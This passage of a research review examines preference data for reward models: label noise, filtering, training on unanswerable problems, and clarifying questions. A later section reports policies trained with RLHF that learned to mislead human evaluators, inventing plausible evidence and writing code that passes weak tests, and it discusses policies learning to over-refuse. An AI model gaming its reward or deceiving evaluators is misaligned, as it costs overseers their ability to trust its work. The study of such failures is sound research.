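**Effective sample size** concerns how much a dataset's extra examples improve the reward model. If accuracy stops rising after 10,000 of 80,000 pairs, the other 70,000 add little. Doubling the number of examples helped most with PKU-SafeRLHF, where each doubling brought a gain of 2.4 to 4.7 per cent. On Reward Bench, which covers tasks outside the training data, more examples often didn't help. PKU-SafeRLHF was the best dataset for safety at every size, and 10,000 of its examples did better than 140,000 from HH-RLHF.

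**Noise invariance** is the share of a reward model's best accuracy that remains after a random fraction of the labels is flipped. For example, a model whose accuracy falls from 80 to 76 per cent has a noise invariance of 95 per cent. When Shen and colleagues flipped 30 per cent of labels, 14 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept between 89 and 95 per cent of their best accuracy. They conclude that performance holds up until 30 to 40 per cent of labels are wrong.

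The Bradley-Terry model explains this tolerance. If a share *q* of annotators prefer answer A, and a random share *p* of labels are flipped, the share recorded as preferring A is

*q*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *q*)*p*

With *q* = 0.8 and *p* = 0.3, this is 0.62. The fitted score gap shrinks from 1.39 to 0.49, but A still ranks first, as it would for any *p* below 0.5. Consistent with this, Shen and colleagues found that noise moved the predicted probabilities towards 0.5 instead of reversing them.

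A model can keep most of its best accuracy, though, and still do barely better than guessing. A 7-billion-parameter model kept 78.9 per cent of its best accuracy on HH-RLHF. If that best was 70 per cent, its accuracy fell to 55 per cent. Smaller score gaps also weaken policy training. With the earlier penalty setting of 0.5, the smaller gap moves a policy from even odds to only 2.7 to 1, instead of 16 to 1. Later studies therefore test the policy as well. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) measures win rates after flipping 0, 20 and 40 per cent of labels.

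More importantly, missing context reverses the right label for particular people on particular prompts, rather than flipping labels at random. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. We therefore can't infer how well a dataset tolerates missing context from how well it tolerates random flips.

**Information content** measures how different the two answers in a pair are. A separate model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and Shen and colleagues call a pair "high information" if the cosine similarity between the two lists is below 0.8. Two recipes for the same soup would probably score above 0.8, while a recipe and a refusal would probably score below it. HH-RLHF had many more pairs with similar answers than UltraFeedback. Training on high-information pairs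 often helped the smallest model but made little difference to the larger ones.

### Pairs that differ in many ways at once

Very different answers are easy to tell apart, but the label doesn't show which difference led to the preference. If one answer is correct, long and confident, and the other is wrong, short and hesitant, a preference for the first fits a rule favouring accuracy, length or confidence equally well.

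Annotators can confuse such differences too. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had models write answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity, and found that assertiveness skewed how many factual errors people noticed. They also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models disproportionately more assertive.

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, tried to make the reason for a preference clearer by keeping the differences between the two answers as small as possible. In their method, CLAIR, the policy writes an answer and a stronger model, GPT-4-turbo, revises it. The revision becomes the preferred answer and the original the rejected one. For example, one answer wrongly stated that two of the five restaurants in a table were in Paris, and the revision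 corrected this to three.

They compared CLAIR with three other ways of making pairs, using the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts each time:

- Llama 3 8B Instruct, the policy, writes two answers and GPT-4-turbo picks the better one.
- Other models write two answers, and the preference comes from UltraFeedback's existing judgements.
- The policy writes one answer and GPT-4-turbo writes another from scratch, which automatically counts as better.

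The policy was trained on each dataset with five methods, and the table shows the best result for each dataset, in percentage points gained. MixEval-Hard is a set of difficult questions with known answers, and AlpacaEval uses a language model to compare answers. Word overlap is the share of all words in a pair that appear in both answers.

| Source of the pairs | Word overlap | MixEval-Hard, June 2024 | MixEval-Hard, August 2024 | AlpacaEval |
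|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal revision (CLAIR) | 43% | 7.65 | 5.95 | 5.08 |
| Policy's own answers, judged | 39% | 4.65 | 5.35 | 7.63 |
| Other models' answers, judged | 18% | 2.70 | 4.80 | 2.94 |
| Stronger model's answer preferred | 24% | 2.45 | 5.05 | 6.99 |

Training on CLAIR's pairs raised the policy's score in the June test by 7.65 points, from 41.45, which closed 45 per cent of the gap with GPT-4-turbo. The most useful comparison is with the unrevised pairs in the last row, because GPT-4-turbo wrote the preferred answers in both datasets. Training on the unrevised pairs with the method that worked best for CLAIR lowered the score by 1.70 points, so CLAIR's gain didn't come simply from imitating a stronger model.

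CLAIR's advantage was smaller in the August test and disappeared on AlpacaEval, where pairs of the policy's own answers, ranked by a judge, did best. The MixEval-Hard figures also come from the best of 18 checkpoints, chosen by its score on that same test. CLAIR still led on the average over all checkpoints, with 2.93 points against 1.60 in June and 4.39 against 3.52 in August.

CLAIR's success also depended on the training method. With ordinary DPO it gained only 0.55 points in June, while judged pairs of the policy's own answers gained 4.00. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute this to another gap in preference data: a label doesn't show whether the preferred answer is good. If a policy usually writes answers that rate 9 out of 10, training it to imitate an 8 because the alternative was a 6 could make it worse. About 80 per cent of the preferred answers in UltraFeedback came from models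 weaker than the policy.

DPO only widens the difference between the two answers' probabilities, so it can make both more likely or both less likely. Anchored preference optimization (APO) also controls whether each probability rises or falls. One version, APO-zero, raises the preferred answer's probability and lowers the rejected answer's. It suits preferred answers that are better than the policy's own. The other version, APO-down, lowers both probabilities but lowers the rejected answer's more. It suits preferred answers that are worse than the policy's own.

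The revisions were not minimal. GPT-4-turbo had instructions to improve clarity, correctness and engagement together, and its revision of the restaurant answer also added a remark about Paris as a culinary capital. Even a minimal revision can't supply missing context. Rewriting the technical colchicine answer in plain words, with the dose information unchanged, would isolate vocabulary as the reason for the preference, but whether the rewrite is better would still depend on who is asking.

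### Errors, minority views and underspecified prompts

A label that conflicts with the majority can be a mistake, a minority view or the result of information missing from the prompt. In the colchicine example, a filter that treats all three as mistakes would discard every label from a doctor's request. When the dataset omits the asker's profile, the reward model scores the plain answer 0.85 higher than the alternative, so each of these labels has a strength of −0.85. Ten models trained on the same data would all give these labels a negative strength.

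Removing the pairs with negative strength would delete every doctor's label and keep every layperson's. Training the policy as before on the unfiltered pairs would give odds of 5.4 to 1 in favour of the plain answer. After filtering, the remaining labels would all favour the plain answer, so they would not limit how far the odds could rise. Agreement and measured accuracy would both improve, but the policy would serve doctors worse.

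The main studies made some checks on the pairs they flagged, but none of these checks separates the three causes.

| Study | Labels it flags | Check on the flagged pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Yeh and Li | Those that most of six public reward models reject | Read 50 and found many poor prompts, without counting causes |
| Wang and colleagues | Those that ten models trained on the same data reject | Compared the labels with GPT-4's |
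| Xu and colleagues, *RLTHF* | Those that fit a reward model's scores badly | Compared them with public labels that a reward model had already corrected |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | Those that two reward models don't both support | Measured how often people agreed with the flips |

Yeh and Li acknowledge that automatic cleaning may remove minority viewpoints and that, without verified labels, they couldn't measure how many flagged pairs were sound. Human agreement with the flipped labels, as in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, is better evidence that the original labels were wrong, but a new annotator who lacks the same context will agree with a wrong flip. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found labels that conflicted with a reward model in most task categories and used this to argue for filtering, but a conflict alone doesn't show whether the label or the reward model is wrong.

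*Elephant in the Room* (2024) cleaned HH-RLHF and used a "vague" category for pairs whose responses even people struggle to tell apart. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) protects rare prompts. It compares each pair with the 15 whose prompts are most similar, and flags the pair if those examples raise or lower the likelihood of its label by an unusual amount. Gemini 3.1 Pro can then judge whether the label is wrong. Repairing or removing the flagged pairs in HH-RLHF raised reward accuracy by 0.5 to 0.6 per cent, even without Gemini's judgement.

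To decide which prompts are rare, Song and colleagues count how many other records have a given record among their 15 nearest neighbours. They exempt it from deletion if

1 − (that count / 15) > 0.9

so only records with a count of 0 or 1 qualify. This protects unusual questions, but not unusual answers to common ones. If many people ask about colchicine, the doctors' and laypeople's requests are close neighbours with opposite labels, which is exactly the kind of contradiction the method looks for.

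*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) uses the opposite filter. To train a reward model for a minority group, it keeps the group's pairs that conflict with a general reward model and drops those that agree, on the grounds that the conflicts show what is distinctive about the group. The filter requires a record of each annotator's group, and it keeps the group's mistakes along with its real preferences.

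A team can check its filter by drawing 200 flagged and 200 unflagged pairs at random and having people judge, without seeing the label or the flag, whether each record contains enough information to choose between the responses. If 30 per cent of the flagged pairs lack a deciding fact, compared with 10 per cent of the unflagged pairs, the filter is disproportionately deleting cases that depend on missing context. The judges can also sort the flagged pairs by remedy. The team can then correct labels that the record shows to be wrong, recover missing facts that the choice depends on, and keep disagreements about taste together with the annotator's identity.

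## Experiments on what policies learn from incomplete prompts

Filtering out pairs with missing information also changes the mix of prompts the policy trains on. If every remaining prompt has an answer, training never rewards the policy for detecting that something is missing. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured this effect in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* by varying the share of unanswerable maths problems in the training data.

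### Deleting facts from maths problems

The researchers started with DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,307 competition problems with known answers. They had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite some of the problems to make them unanswerable. It could delete a key fact, make a fact vague, add impossible conditions, make the question about something not in the problem, or delete the question. It used whichever change suited the problem, and could leave the problem unchanged if none did.

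In one original problem, consecutive positive integers beginning with 1 are written on a blackboard. Someone erases one number, and the rest average 35 and 7/17. The task is to find the erased number, which is 7. If the problem omits the starting point, the integers could also begin at 10, 18 or 27, which would make the erased number 40, 21 or 37 respectively. A policy with standard training assumed that there were 18 integers and answered 37. A policy that had also trained on unanswerable problems replied "I don't know". It reasoned incorrectly that there were infinitely many possibilities, when there are only four, but the reward depended only on the final answer.

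The reward was 1 for a correct answer to an answerable problem, 1 for "I don't know" on an unanswerable one, and 0 for anything else. Asking for the missing number therefore got a reward of 0. Every prompt, in training and testing, ended with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

Standard training, which used only answerable problems, made the policies refuse less often. The share of unanswerable problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused in UMWP, a human-written set, fell from 30 per cent before training to 8 per cent afterwards. The table compares standard training with training in which unanswerable problems replaced 10 per cent of the data. All figures are percentages.

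| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, unanswerable maths by people (UMWP) | 1 → 81 | 8 → 85 | 0 → 4 | 0 → 79 |
| Refusals, unanswerable maths by o3-mini | 1 → 73 | 2 → 90 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 75 |
| Refusals, unanswerable factual questions (SelfAware) | 1 → 94 | 9 → 99 | 16 → 35 | 1 → 70 |
| Accuracy, school maths (GSM8K) | 90 → 88 | 90 → 85 | 80 → 80 | 83 → 79 |
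| Accuracy, harder maths (MATH-500) | 70 → 70 | 72 → 72 | 70 → 70 | 43 → 40 |
| Accuracy, competition maths (AMC23) | 55 → 47 | 57 → 50 | 57 → 47 | 15 → 12 |

Three of the four policies learned to refuse most unanswerable problems. The results on UMWP are the most convincing, because a policy that had only learned to spot o3-mini's edits would not have done so well on problems that people wrote. Accuracy fell most on AMC23, where all four policies did worse. AMC23 has only 40 problems, so a fall from 55 to 47 per cent is about three problems, although the researchers averaged eight runs to reduce the noise.

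Shi and colleagues conclude from the SelfAware results that the policies learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. But all the tests with answerable questions were in maths. A policy that refused every factual question, even one asking for the capital of France, would also score close to 100 per cent on SelfAware. Testing the claim would require answerable factual questions with the same invitation to say "I don't know".

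The labels also contained errors. Two of the researchers checked a random sample of o3-mini's rewritten problems and judged 87 per cent of them unanswerable, though they agreed only moderately with each other. In the other 13 per cent, the reward could favour refusing a problem that had an answer. When rewritten problems make up 10 per cent of the training data, about 1.3 per cent of the data has this error.

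### How the mixing ratio changes the incentive

The reward rule makes it possible to work out when refusing pays. Let *p* be the chance that a problem is unanswerable, as far as the policy can tell, and *c* the chance that the policy would solve it if it is answerable. Refusing earns *p* on average, and answering earns (1 − *p*) × *c*, so refusing pays when

*c* < *p* / (1 − *p*)

With no unanswerable problems in training, *p* is 0 and refusing never raises the expected reward, however unlikely the policy is to answer correctly. If the policy can't tell the two kinds of problem apart, *p* equals the share of unanswerable problems in the mix. The table shows the break-even point for each ratio the researchers tried and the approximate average refusal rates on the three unanswerable test sets.

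| Unanswerable share of training data | Refusing pays if the chance of solving is below | Refusals, Qwen2.5-7B | Refusals, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Never pays | Under 20% | 15% |
| 1% | 1% | Under 20% | 15% |
| 10% | 11% | 80% | 15% |
| 30% | 43% | 95% | 90% |
| 50% | 100% | 95% | 95% |

At 50 per cent, a policy that can't distinguish the two kinds of problem should refuse everything it isn't certain to solve. The policies could partly distinguish them, so accuracy on answerable problems fell without collapsing, from about 55 to 45 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36 to 25 per cent for Llama. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stayed between 50 and 53 per cent at every ratio.

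The small maths model hardly learned to refuse when 10 per cent of the training problems were unanswerable. At 30 per cent it did learn, and it kept its accuracy of about 49 per cent on answerable problems, so it could tell many of the two kinds apart. It probably failed at 10 per cent because reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the policy writes. A model that almost never writes "I don't know" is rarely rewarded for it, and tripling the number of unanswerable problems gives it more chances to be rewarded. The speed of learning fits this explanation, since the two instruction-tuned models often reached high refusal rates within 50 training steps, while Qwen2.5-7B, which had no instruction tuning, took 100 to 150.

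### Fine-tuning models to admit that documents are insufficient

Joren and colleagues had much less success teaching abstention by imitation. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on 2,000 questions with retrieved documents, separately for the Musique and HotpotQA datasets. One version of the training data kept all the true answers. Another changed 400 randomly chosen answers to "I don't know", and a third changed 400 answers where the autorater had labelled the documents insufficient. Each cell below gives the percentages of correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers, in that order.

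| Fine-tuning data | Llama, Musique | Llama, HotpotQA | Mistral, Musique | Mistral, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 20 / 54 / 27 | 37 / 40 / 23 | 29 / 12 / 59 | 47 / 9 / 44 |
| True answers only | 29 / 31 / 39 | 39 / 28 / 33 | 31 / 0 / 69 | 43 / 0 / 57 |
| "I don't know" for a random 20% | 27 / 37 / 36 | 39 / 29 / 32 | 23 / 1 / 76 | 42 / 1 / 58 |
| "I don't know" for 20% with insufficient documents | 25 / 39 / 36 | 38 / 30 / 32 | 23 / 2 / 75 | 41 / 2 / 57 |

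The targeted "I don't know" examples raised abstention by 2 to 7 percentage points and lowered correct answers by 1 to 8 points, compared with fine-tuning on true answers only. But in all four cases the models abstained less than before any fine-tuning. Mistral's result on Musique was the worst, because it gave fewer correct answers and more wrong ones.

Several differences could explain why Shi and colleagues got a much larger effect. The most important may be how consistently the training data linked missing information to refusal. In the maths data, apart from labelling errors, refusing was the only way to earn a reward on an unanswerable problem. In the targeted version of the document data, only 400 of the 2,000 examples had "I don't know" as the answer. The autorater found that 55 per cent of a Musique sample lacked enough information. If the training questions were similar, about 1,100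 of them lacked enough information, and 700 of those still had the true answer as the target. The model would then have seen more examples of answering without enough information than of abstaining.

The random and targeted versions also produced almost the same abstention rates, at 37 and 39 per cent for Llama on Musique. This suggests the models learned roughly how often to say "I don't know" but not when to say it.

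The training methods differed too. Fine-tuning makes a model imitate a fixed answer, whereas reinforcement learning lets it try both answering and refusing on the same kind of problem and compares the rewards. The tests also differed. Every question in the maths refusal tests was unanswerable, so the ideal refusal rate was 100 per cent, but Joren and colleagues measured abstention across all questions, many of which came with documents sufficient to answer them.

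Leaving the model alone and deciding separately whether to show its answer worked better. A small statistical model used the autorater's verdict and the language model's stated confidence to predict which answers were wrong, and withheld those most likely to be. For Gemma 27B on HotpotQA, using both signals instead of confidence alone added more than 10 points to the accuracy of the answers shown at the most cautious settings. For Gemma on Musique, adding the verdict made no difference.

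### Answers that rest on facts the policy lacks

In the version with only true answers, some training answers rested on facts that the policy didn't have. Llama answered 2.8 per cent of Musique questions correctly without documents, so when the documents lacked the answer, it usually had no way to derive the target. Fine-tuning still made the target more probable. A model can fit such examples by memorising each fact, but it can also fit them partly by becoming more likely to name a person or place of the right kind.

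After this fine-tuning, Llama's abstentions on Musique fell by 22 percentage points. Correct answers rose by 10 points and wrong answers by 13. Mistral stopped abstaining altogether, which raised its correct answers by 3 points and its wrong answers by 9. On HotpotQA, it gave fewer correct answers than before.

The experiment did not separate examples whose facts the model knew from examples whose facts it didn't know, so it can't show how much of the damage the unknown facts caused. Fine-tuning on short, direct answers may discourage abstention even when the model knows every fact. A cleaner test would sample the policy's answers to each question several times before training, then train one copy on questions the policy sometimes gets right and another on an equal number it never gets right.

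A team could use the same sampling to screen prompts. If the policy never produces the target answer and the prompt lacks the necessary fact, the team can add the fact to the prompt or change the target to an admission that information is missing.

This problem can also arise with preference pairs. Suppose an annotator looks up the current president and prefers an answer that gives the right name to one that recommends that the user check. A policy that has neither the date nor a search tool can't learn from this pair how to name the right president next year. It may learn only to give a name instead of that recommendation.

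### Rewarding a question by what happens next

A policy that abstains avoids giving a wrong answer but leaves the user's question unanswered. When the user has the missing information, asking for it is usually better. Ordinary preference labels do little to teach a policy to ask, because annotators compare single responses and can't see how the conversation would continue after a question.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, instead based the label on how the conversation turned out. Their data consisted of short factual questions from Google searches, with a set of answers that different people had in mind. The labelling worked as follows:

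1. The model writes six candidate clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. Simulated users, one for each expected answer, reply to every clarifying question.
3. A second model uses each reply to write a final answer.
4. Each candidate's score is the share of users who end up with the answer they expected.
5. The candidate with the higher score wins the comparison, and a tie between a question and a direct answer goes to the direct answer.

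If half the people asking about a football record mean soccer and half mean American football, a direct answer about soccer scores 0.5. Asking which sport the user means can score 1, but after asking which country the user lives in, the second model might still have to guess the sport. The tie rule discourages questions that add a turn without helping anyone.

The researchers trained three small models with DPO on these labels. For comparison, they used labels from Starling, a public reward model trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single responses. The table gives F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missing and wrong answers.

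| System | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, no preference training | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, labels from single responses | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, labels from outcomes | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, labels from outcomes | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Outcome labels beat single-response labels by 4 to 6 points for every model. This also helps explain an earlier finding that a language-model judge rated clarifying questions lower than answers covering several interpretations, since the judge was not shown the better answers that those questions make possible.

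The gain may be smaller with real users, because GPT-4 played the user in the tests and knew the expected answer. Zhang, Knox and Choi discarded replies that contained the answer itself, but a reply can still give a strong hint. Always asking a clarifying question improved scores about as much on unambiguous questions as on ambiguous ones, even though the unambiguous ones should have needed no clarification. All the systems that asked questions benefited from these hints, so the comparison between types of label is more reliable than the comparison with direct answers.

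Deciding when to ask was harder. The Llama 2 version that could choose whether to ask did so about 56 per cent of the time. Its decisions matched people's labels of which questions were ambiguous in 53.7 per cent of cases, compared with 52.1 per cent for random decisions at the same rate. A separate classifier matched the labels in 59.0 per cent of cases but produced a slightly lower F1, at 23.9 against 24.3. One reason may be that asking helps only if the model can use the reply, which the labels don't measure.

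A model can also be unsure about different things from those people find ambiguous. The researchers generated some of the example questions from human-written lists of answers, and others from the different answers Llama 2 gave when sampled repeatedly. For Llama 2, examples based on its own answers worked better than those based on the human-written lists, with an F1 of 28.3 against 25.9. For Gemma, the examples based on Llama 2's answers were only 0.6 points better. A team may therefore need to find out where its own policy is uncertain instead of reusing another model's clarifying questions.

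### When reward rises but the questions don't improve

Rewarding the outcome works less well over longer conversations. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* that an agent's reward can rise during training while its questions become no more informative.

One of their tasks was MediQ, in which the agent receives a short description of a patient, asks questions and chooses a diagnosis or other medical answer from a list. The researchers counted the new clinical facts that each question brought out. They also measured whether the agent's confidence moved towards the right answer after each reply. During training, reward rose, the agent's confidence updates improved slightly, and the number of new facts per question levelled off or fell.

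They then replaced every patient reply with "Unknown" and measured the effect on the agent's score.

| Agent | Score with real replies | Score with "Unknown" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 41.25 | 30.50 | 10.75 |
| After reinforcement learning | 61.00 | 55.50 | 5.50 |

Without any information from the patient, the trained agent scored 25 points higher than the untrained one. Training had mostly improved what the agent did with the opening description, and the conversation contributed less than before. The agent also became more likely to stick with its initial judgement. (The paper's main results give a score of 50.5 for ordinary training on this task, so the two tests probably used different runs or settings.)

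Zou and colleagues explain this through two skills that depend on each other: asking informative questions and using the replies. If the agent ignores replies, good and bad questions lead to the same reward, so training can't favour the good ones. But if the agent asks uninformative questions, it gets little practice at using replies. An agent that starts out weak at both can stay that way for many training steps.

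Their remedy adds a small signal for each step. A question gets a positive mark if it brings out new information and a negative mark if it doesn't. Training then shifts credit from the steps with negative marks to those with positive marks in the same conversation. These changes sum to zero, so the agent can't increase its total credit simply by asking more questions. If two of five questions were useful, each of those gains 1/2 and each of the others loses 1/3, multiplied by a chosen strength. A second set of marks records whether the agent's confidence in the right answer rose after each reply, so the right answer must be known during training.

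With both sets of marks, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 50.5 to 61.3 on MediQ and from 21.3 to 42.3 on the harder version of a troubleshooting task. The marked versions beat ordinary training in 27 of 28 comparisons. Qwen2.5-7B's largest gain, from 18.3 to 80.3 on a task about inferring preferences, is less certain. When the researchers randomly reversed 10 per cent of the marks, the score was 40.0, but with 20 per cent reversed it was 65.0. Reversing more marks should not raise the score, so results on this task probably vary a lot between runs.

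A rising success rate is therefore weak evidence that a policy trained to ask questions has learned to gather information. A team can check this without further training by replacing the replies to the policy's questions with "Unknown".

### Answers that became more convincing but not more correct

When neither the policy nor the reward model has the necessary information, the policy may learn to sound right. The best-known evidence comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether people could tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones before and after reinforcement learning.

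In the reading task, a policy based on Llama 2 7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people recruited through Upwork, a freelancing site, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and could write and run their own tests. Both groups evaluated the finished policies but did not supply the training rewards.

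For the reading task, the researchers trained one policy with a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes and another with a reward model based on people's judgements of arguments about the same kind of passage. For the programming task, they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators tended to write a few easy tests. The false positive rate below is the share of wrong answers that people accepted, counting only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

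| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. In the reading task, the trained policies invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. In programming, they wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests. The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained policy, so they weren't making less effort. When Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward instead, correctness improved and the policy misled people far less often.

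The study attributed these results to ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that, in the reading task, the reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. The policy received only a few hundred tokens of each passage, although the passages averaged about 5,000. GPT-4o classified 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened passages as insufficient to determine the answer. When they reran the original training, the policy gave the same letter, A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

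Most of the reading prompts therefore failed both the reward-model test and the policy test. For these prompts, the reward model couldn't recognise the right answer and the policy couldn't find it, so the main thing left to improve was the quality of the argument.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passage, switched to Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they removed the information again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. This difference is strong evidence that restoring the passage made the task learnable.

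The experiment by Chandna and colleagues is weaker evidence about what caused the original policy to mislead people. They attribute the reward hacking entirely to the missing information, but in their run without that information, reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy, so the older model or the other changes must have mattered too. They also didn't repeat the study with human evaluators, the task-specific reward model or the programming task, where the training code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

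The original researchers replied that they set the limits deliberately, because human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole passage either. Chandna and colleagues object that those judges had other ways to check an argument and that the paper never mentions the missing passages. Either way, the human results come from a pipeline that lacked needed information, so they don't show how often a pipeline with complete prompts would produce the same behaviour.

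### Dropping, completing or keeping incomplete prompts

A team may object that filtering out incomplete prompts makes training unrealistic, because people often send them. Up to a fifth of the chat queries that Malaviya and colleagues sampled were incomplete or ambiguous. These experiments provide some evidence about dropping such prompts, completing them, and keeping them with a suitable reward, but none compares the three choices.

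The closest test of dropping incomplete prompts is the version of the maths experiment without unanswerable problems. Policies trained on it almost never refused, so the objection is largely right when a policy will face incomplete requests in use. Dropping a prompt is still better than keeping one whose reward can't identify a good response. The policy learned nothing about which answer was correct from the shortened reading passages.

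Completing a prompt works well when the user supplied the information and the pipeline lost it, as with those passages. The restored prompt is also more realistic, because it matches what the user sent. If the user never supplied the information, completing the prompt means inventing it, and the policy gets no practice with the request as people write it. Adding loosely related documents can also discourage abstention. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question when Joren and colleagues gave it no documents, but on only 18.6 per cent when it had them. Many of the documents contained the answer, so some of that drop was appropriate, but the models also gave many wrong answers when the documents were insufficient.

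Keeping an incomplete prompt requires a decision about which response to reward. Suppose 70 per cent of users mean one thing and 30 per cent another, a right answer is worth 1, and each extra turn costs 0.1. Answering with the likelier meaning is worth 0.7. Asking first is worth 0.9. An answer that states its assumption is worth more still, at 0.97, because only the 30 per cent whose meaning was different have to reply:

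0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.97

This assumes that the user notices the stated assumption and that a wrong first answer does no harm. If a wrong first answer carries a penalty of 1, as it might with a drug dose, the value falls to 0.67 and asking is better. Zhang, Knox and Choi suggest covering several interpretations in one answer as future work. Neither they nor Shi and colleagues trained a policy to state its assumptions, so this option has the least experimental support.

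| Where the information is missing | Treatment of the prompt | Response to reward |
|---|---|---|
| The user supplied it, but the pipeline lost it | Restore it from the log, or drop the prompt if that is impossible | The best answer to the full request |
| The user left it out but can supply it | Keep | A question, or an answer with a stated assumption if a mistake is cheap |
| Nobody in the conversation has it | Keep | Saying what is missing and how to find out |
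| The policy has it, but the grader doesn't | Add it to the grader's input, or drop the prompt until that is possible | The answer that the information supports |

The colchicine question can fall into any of the first three rows, depending on whether the training code deleted the asker's profile, the asker never gave a profession, or nobody has measured the patient's kidney function.

The share of incomplete prompts to keep depends on the policy. Ten per cent was enough for three of the four models that Shi and colleagues trained, while the fourth needed 30 per cent. A team can choose the share by tracking, on separate test prompts, how often the policy answers when a deciding fact is missing and how often it asks or abstains when the prompt is complete. The complete and incomplete test prompts should cover the same subjects, so that a policy can't do well by refusing everything on an unfamiliar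 subject.

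## What developers publish and what written standards require

A team can treat incomplete prompts correctly only if some step in its pipeline identifies them. Of the four pipelines compared below, Nvidia's has the clearest check for missing context, because Nvidia gave its annotators a list of reasons for skipping a task.

### Checks in four published pipelines

InstructGPT is the historical case among the four pipelines. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes how Nvidia's annotators compared the answers in HelpSteer2. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor to that dataset, for which more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions labelled 40,476 pairs. The fourth, *Skywork-Reward-V2*, takes existing pairs from more than 40 public sources and checks or relabels many of them.

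In the table, "not reported" means that the document's main account of its data collection does not mention the item.

| Check | InstructGPT | *HelpSteer2-Preference* | *HelpSteer3-Preference* | *Skywork-Reward-V2* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator guidelines | Excerpts published | Published, with an order of priorities | Published in detail | A general protocol, plus a guideline for each pair |
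| Option to skip or reject | Skip if the task is very unclear | Skip, or mark both answers invalid | Skip for listed reasons, or mark both answers invalid | Not reported |
| Written reasons | Not required | One for each preference | 10 to 50 words for each preference | Not reported |
| Annotator identifiers | Used internally to test reward models on new labelers | Not reported | Not reported; countries given as overall shares | Not reported |
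| System prompt in the reward model's input | No separate system prompt | Not reported | Not reported; earlier turns included | Not reported; earlier turns included |
| Filter for incomplete prompts | Only the labelers' skips | Only the annotators' skips | Flags for missing files, images, web pages and dates | Not reported |

For HelpSteer3-Preference, Nvidia told annotators to leave a task unrated if it required a web page, an image, the current date or a file whose text was not in the conversation. These reasons cover several of the gaps that mechanical checks are meant to find. Counting how often annotators skipped a task for each reason would give a team a rough measure of missing context with almost no extra work.

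Removing the flagged tasks from the dataset also removes the pairs that could teach a model to report that a file is missing.

Nvidia kept ambiguous requests in its data. It asked annotators to prefer an answer that addresses an ambiguity or a false premise, and said that a clarifying question is sometimes the best response. It also told them not to penalise an answer for following a natural reading of the request.

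The guidelines also told annotators to judge whether an answer was up to date as of the end of July 2024. Spain won its fourth European football championship that month, so an answer crediting it with three was outdated. Nvidia told annotators not to penalise such an answer if it stated how recent its information was. Because the date is the same for every pair, it removes a source of hidden context, as does the rule to assume that a medical question comes from a layperson.

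The colchicine question would not have reached the rating stage, because annotators also had to skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice. The dataset therefore leaves out many of the questions where the asker's situation matters most.

### What written reasons and agreement filters do

Annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* chose among six strengths of preference, three in each direction, or indicated that neither answer was valid. In an example from their guidelines, someone asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco, and the two answers are 8 pm and 10 pm. Both are wrong, so neither is valid, but none of the options records the correct time, which is 5 am the next day in winter and 4 am in summer.

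If the answers had been 5 am and 4 am, the choice would have depended on the date. The annotator could have skipped the task, but the form had no option for recording that a particular fact was missing.

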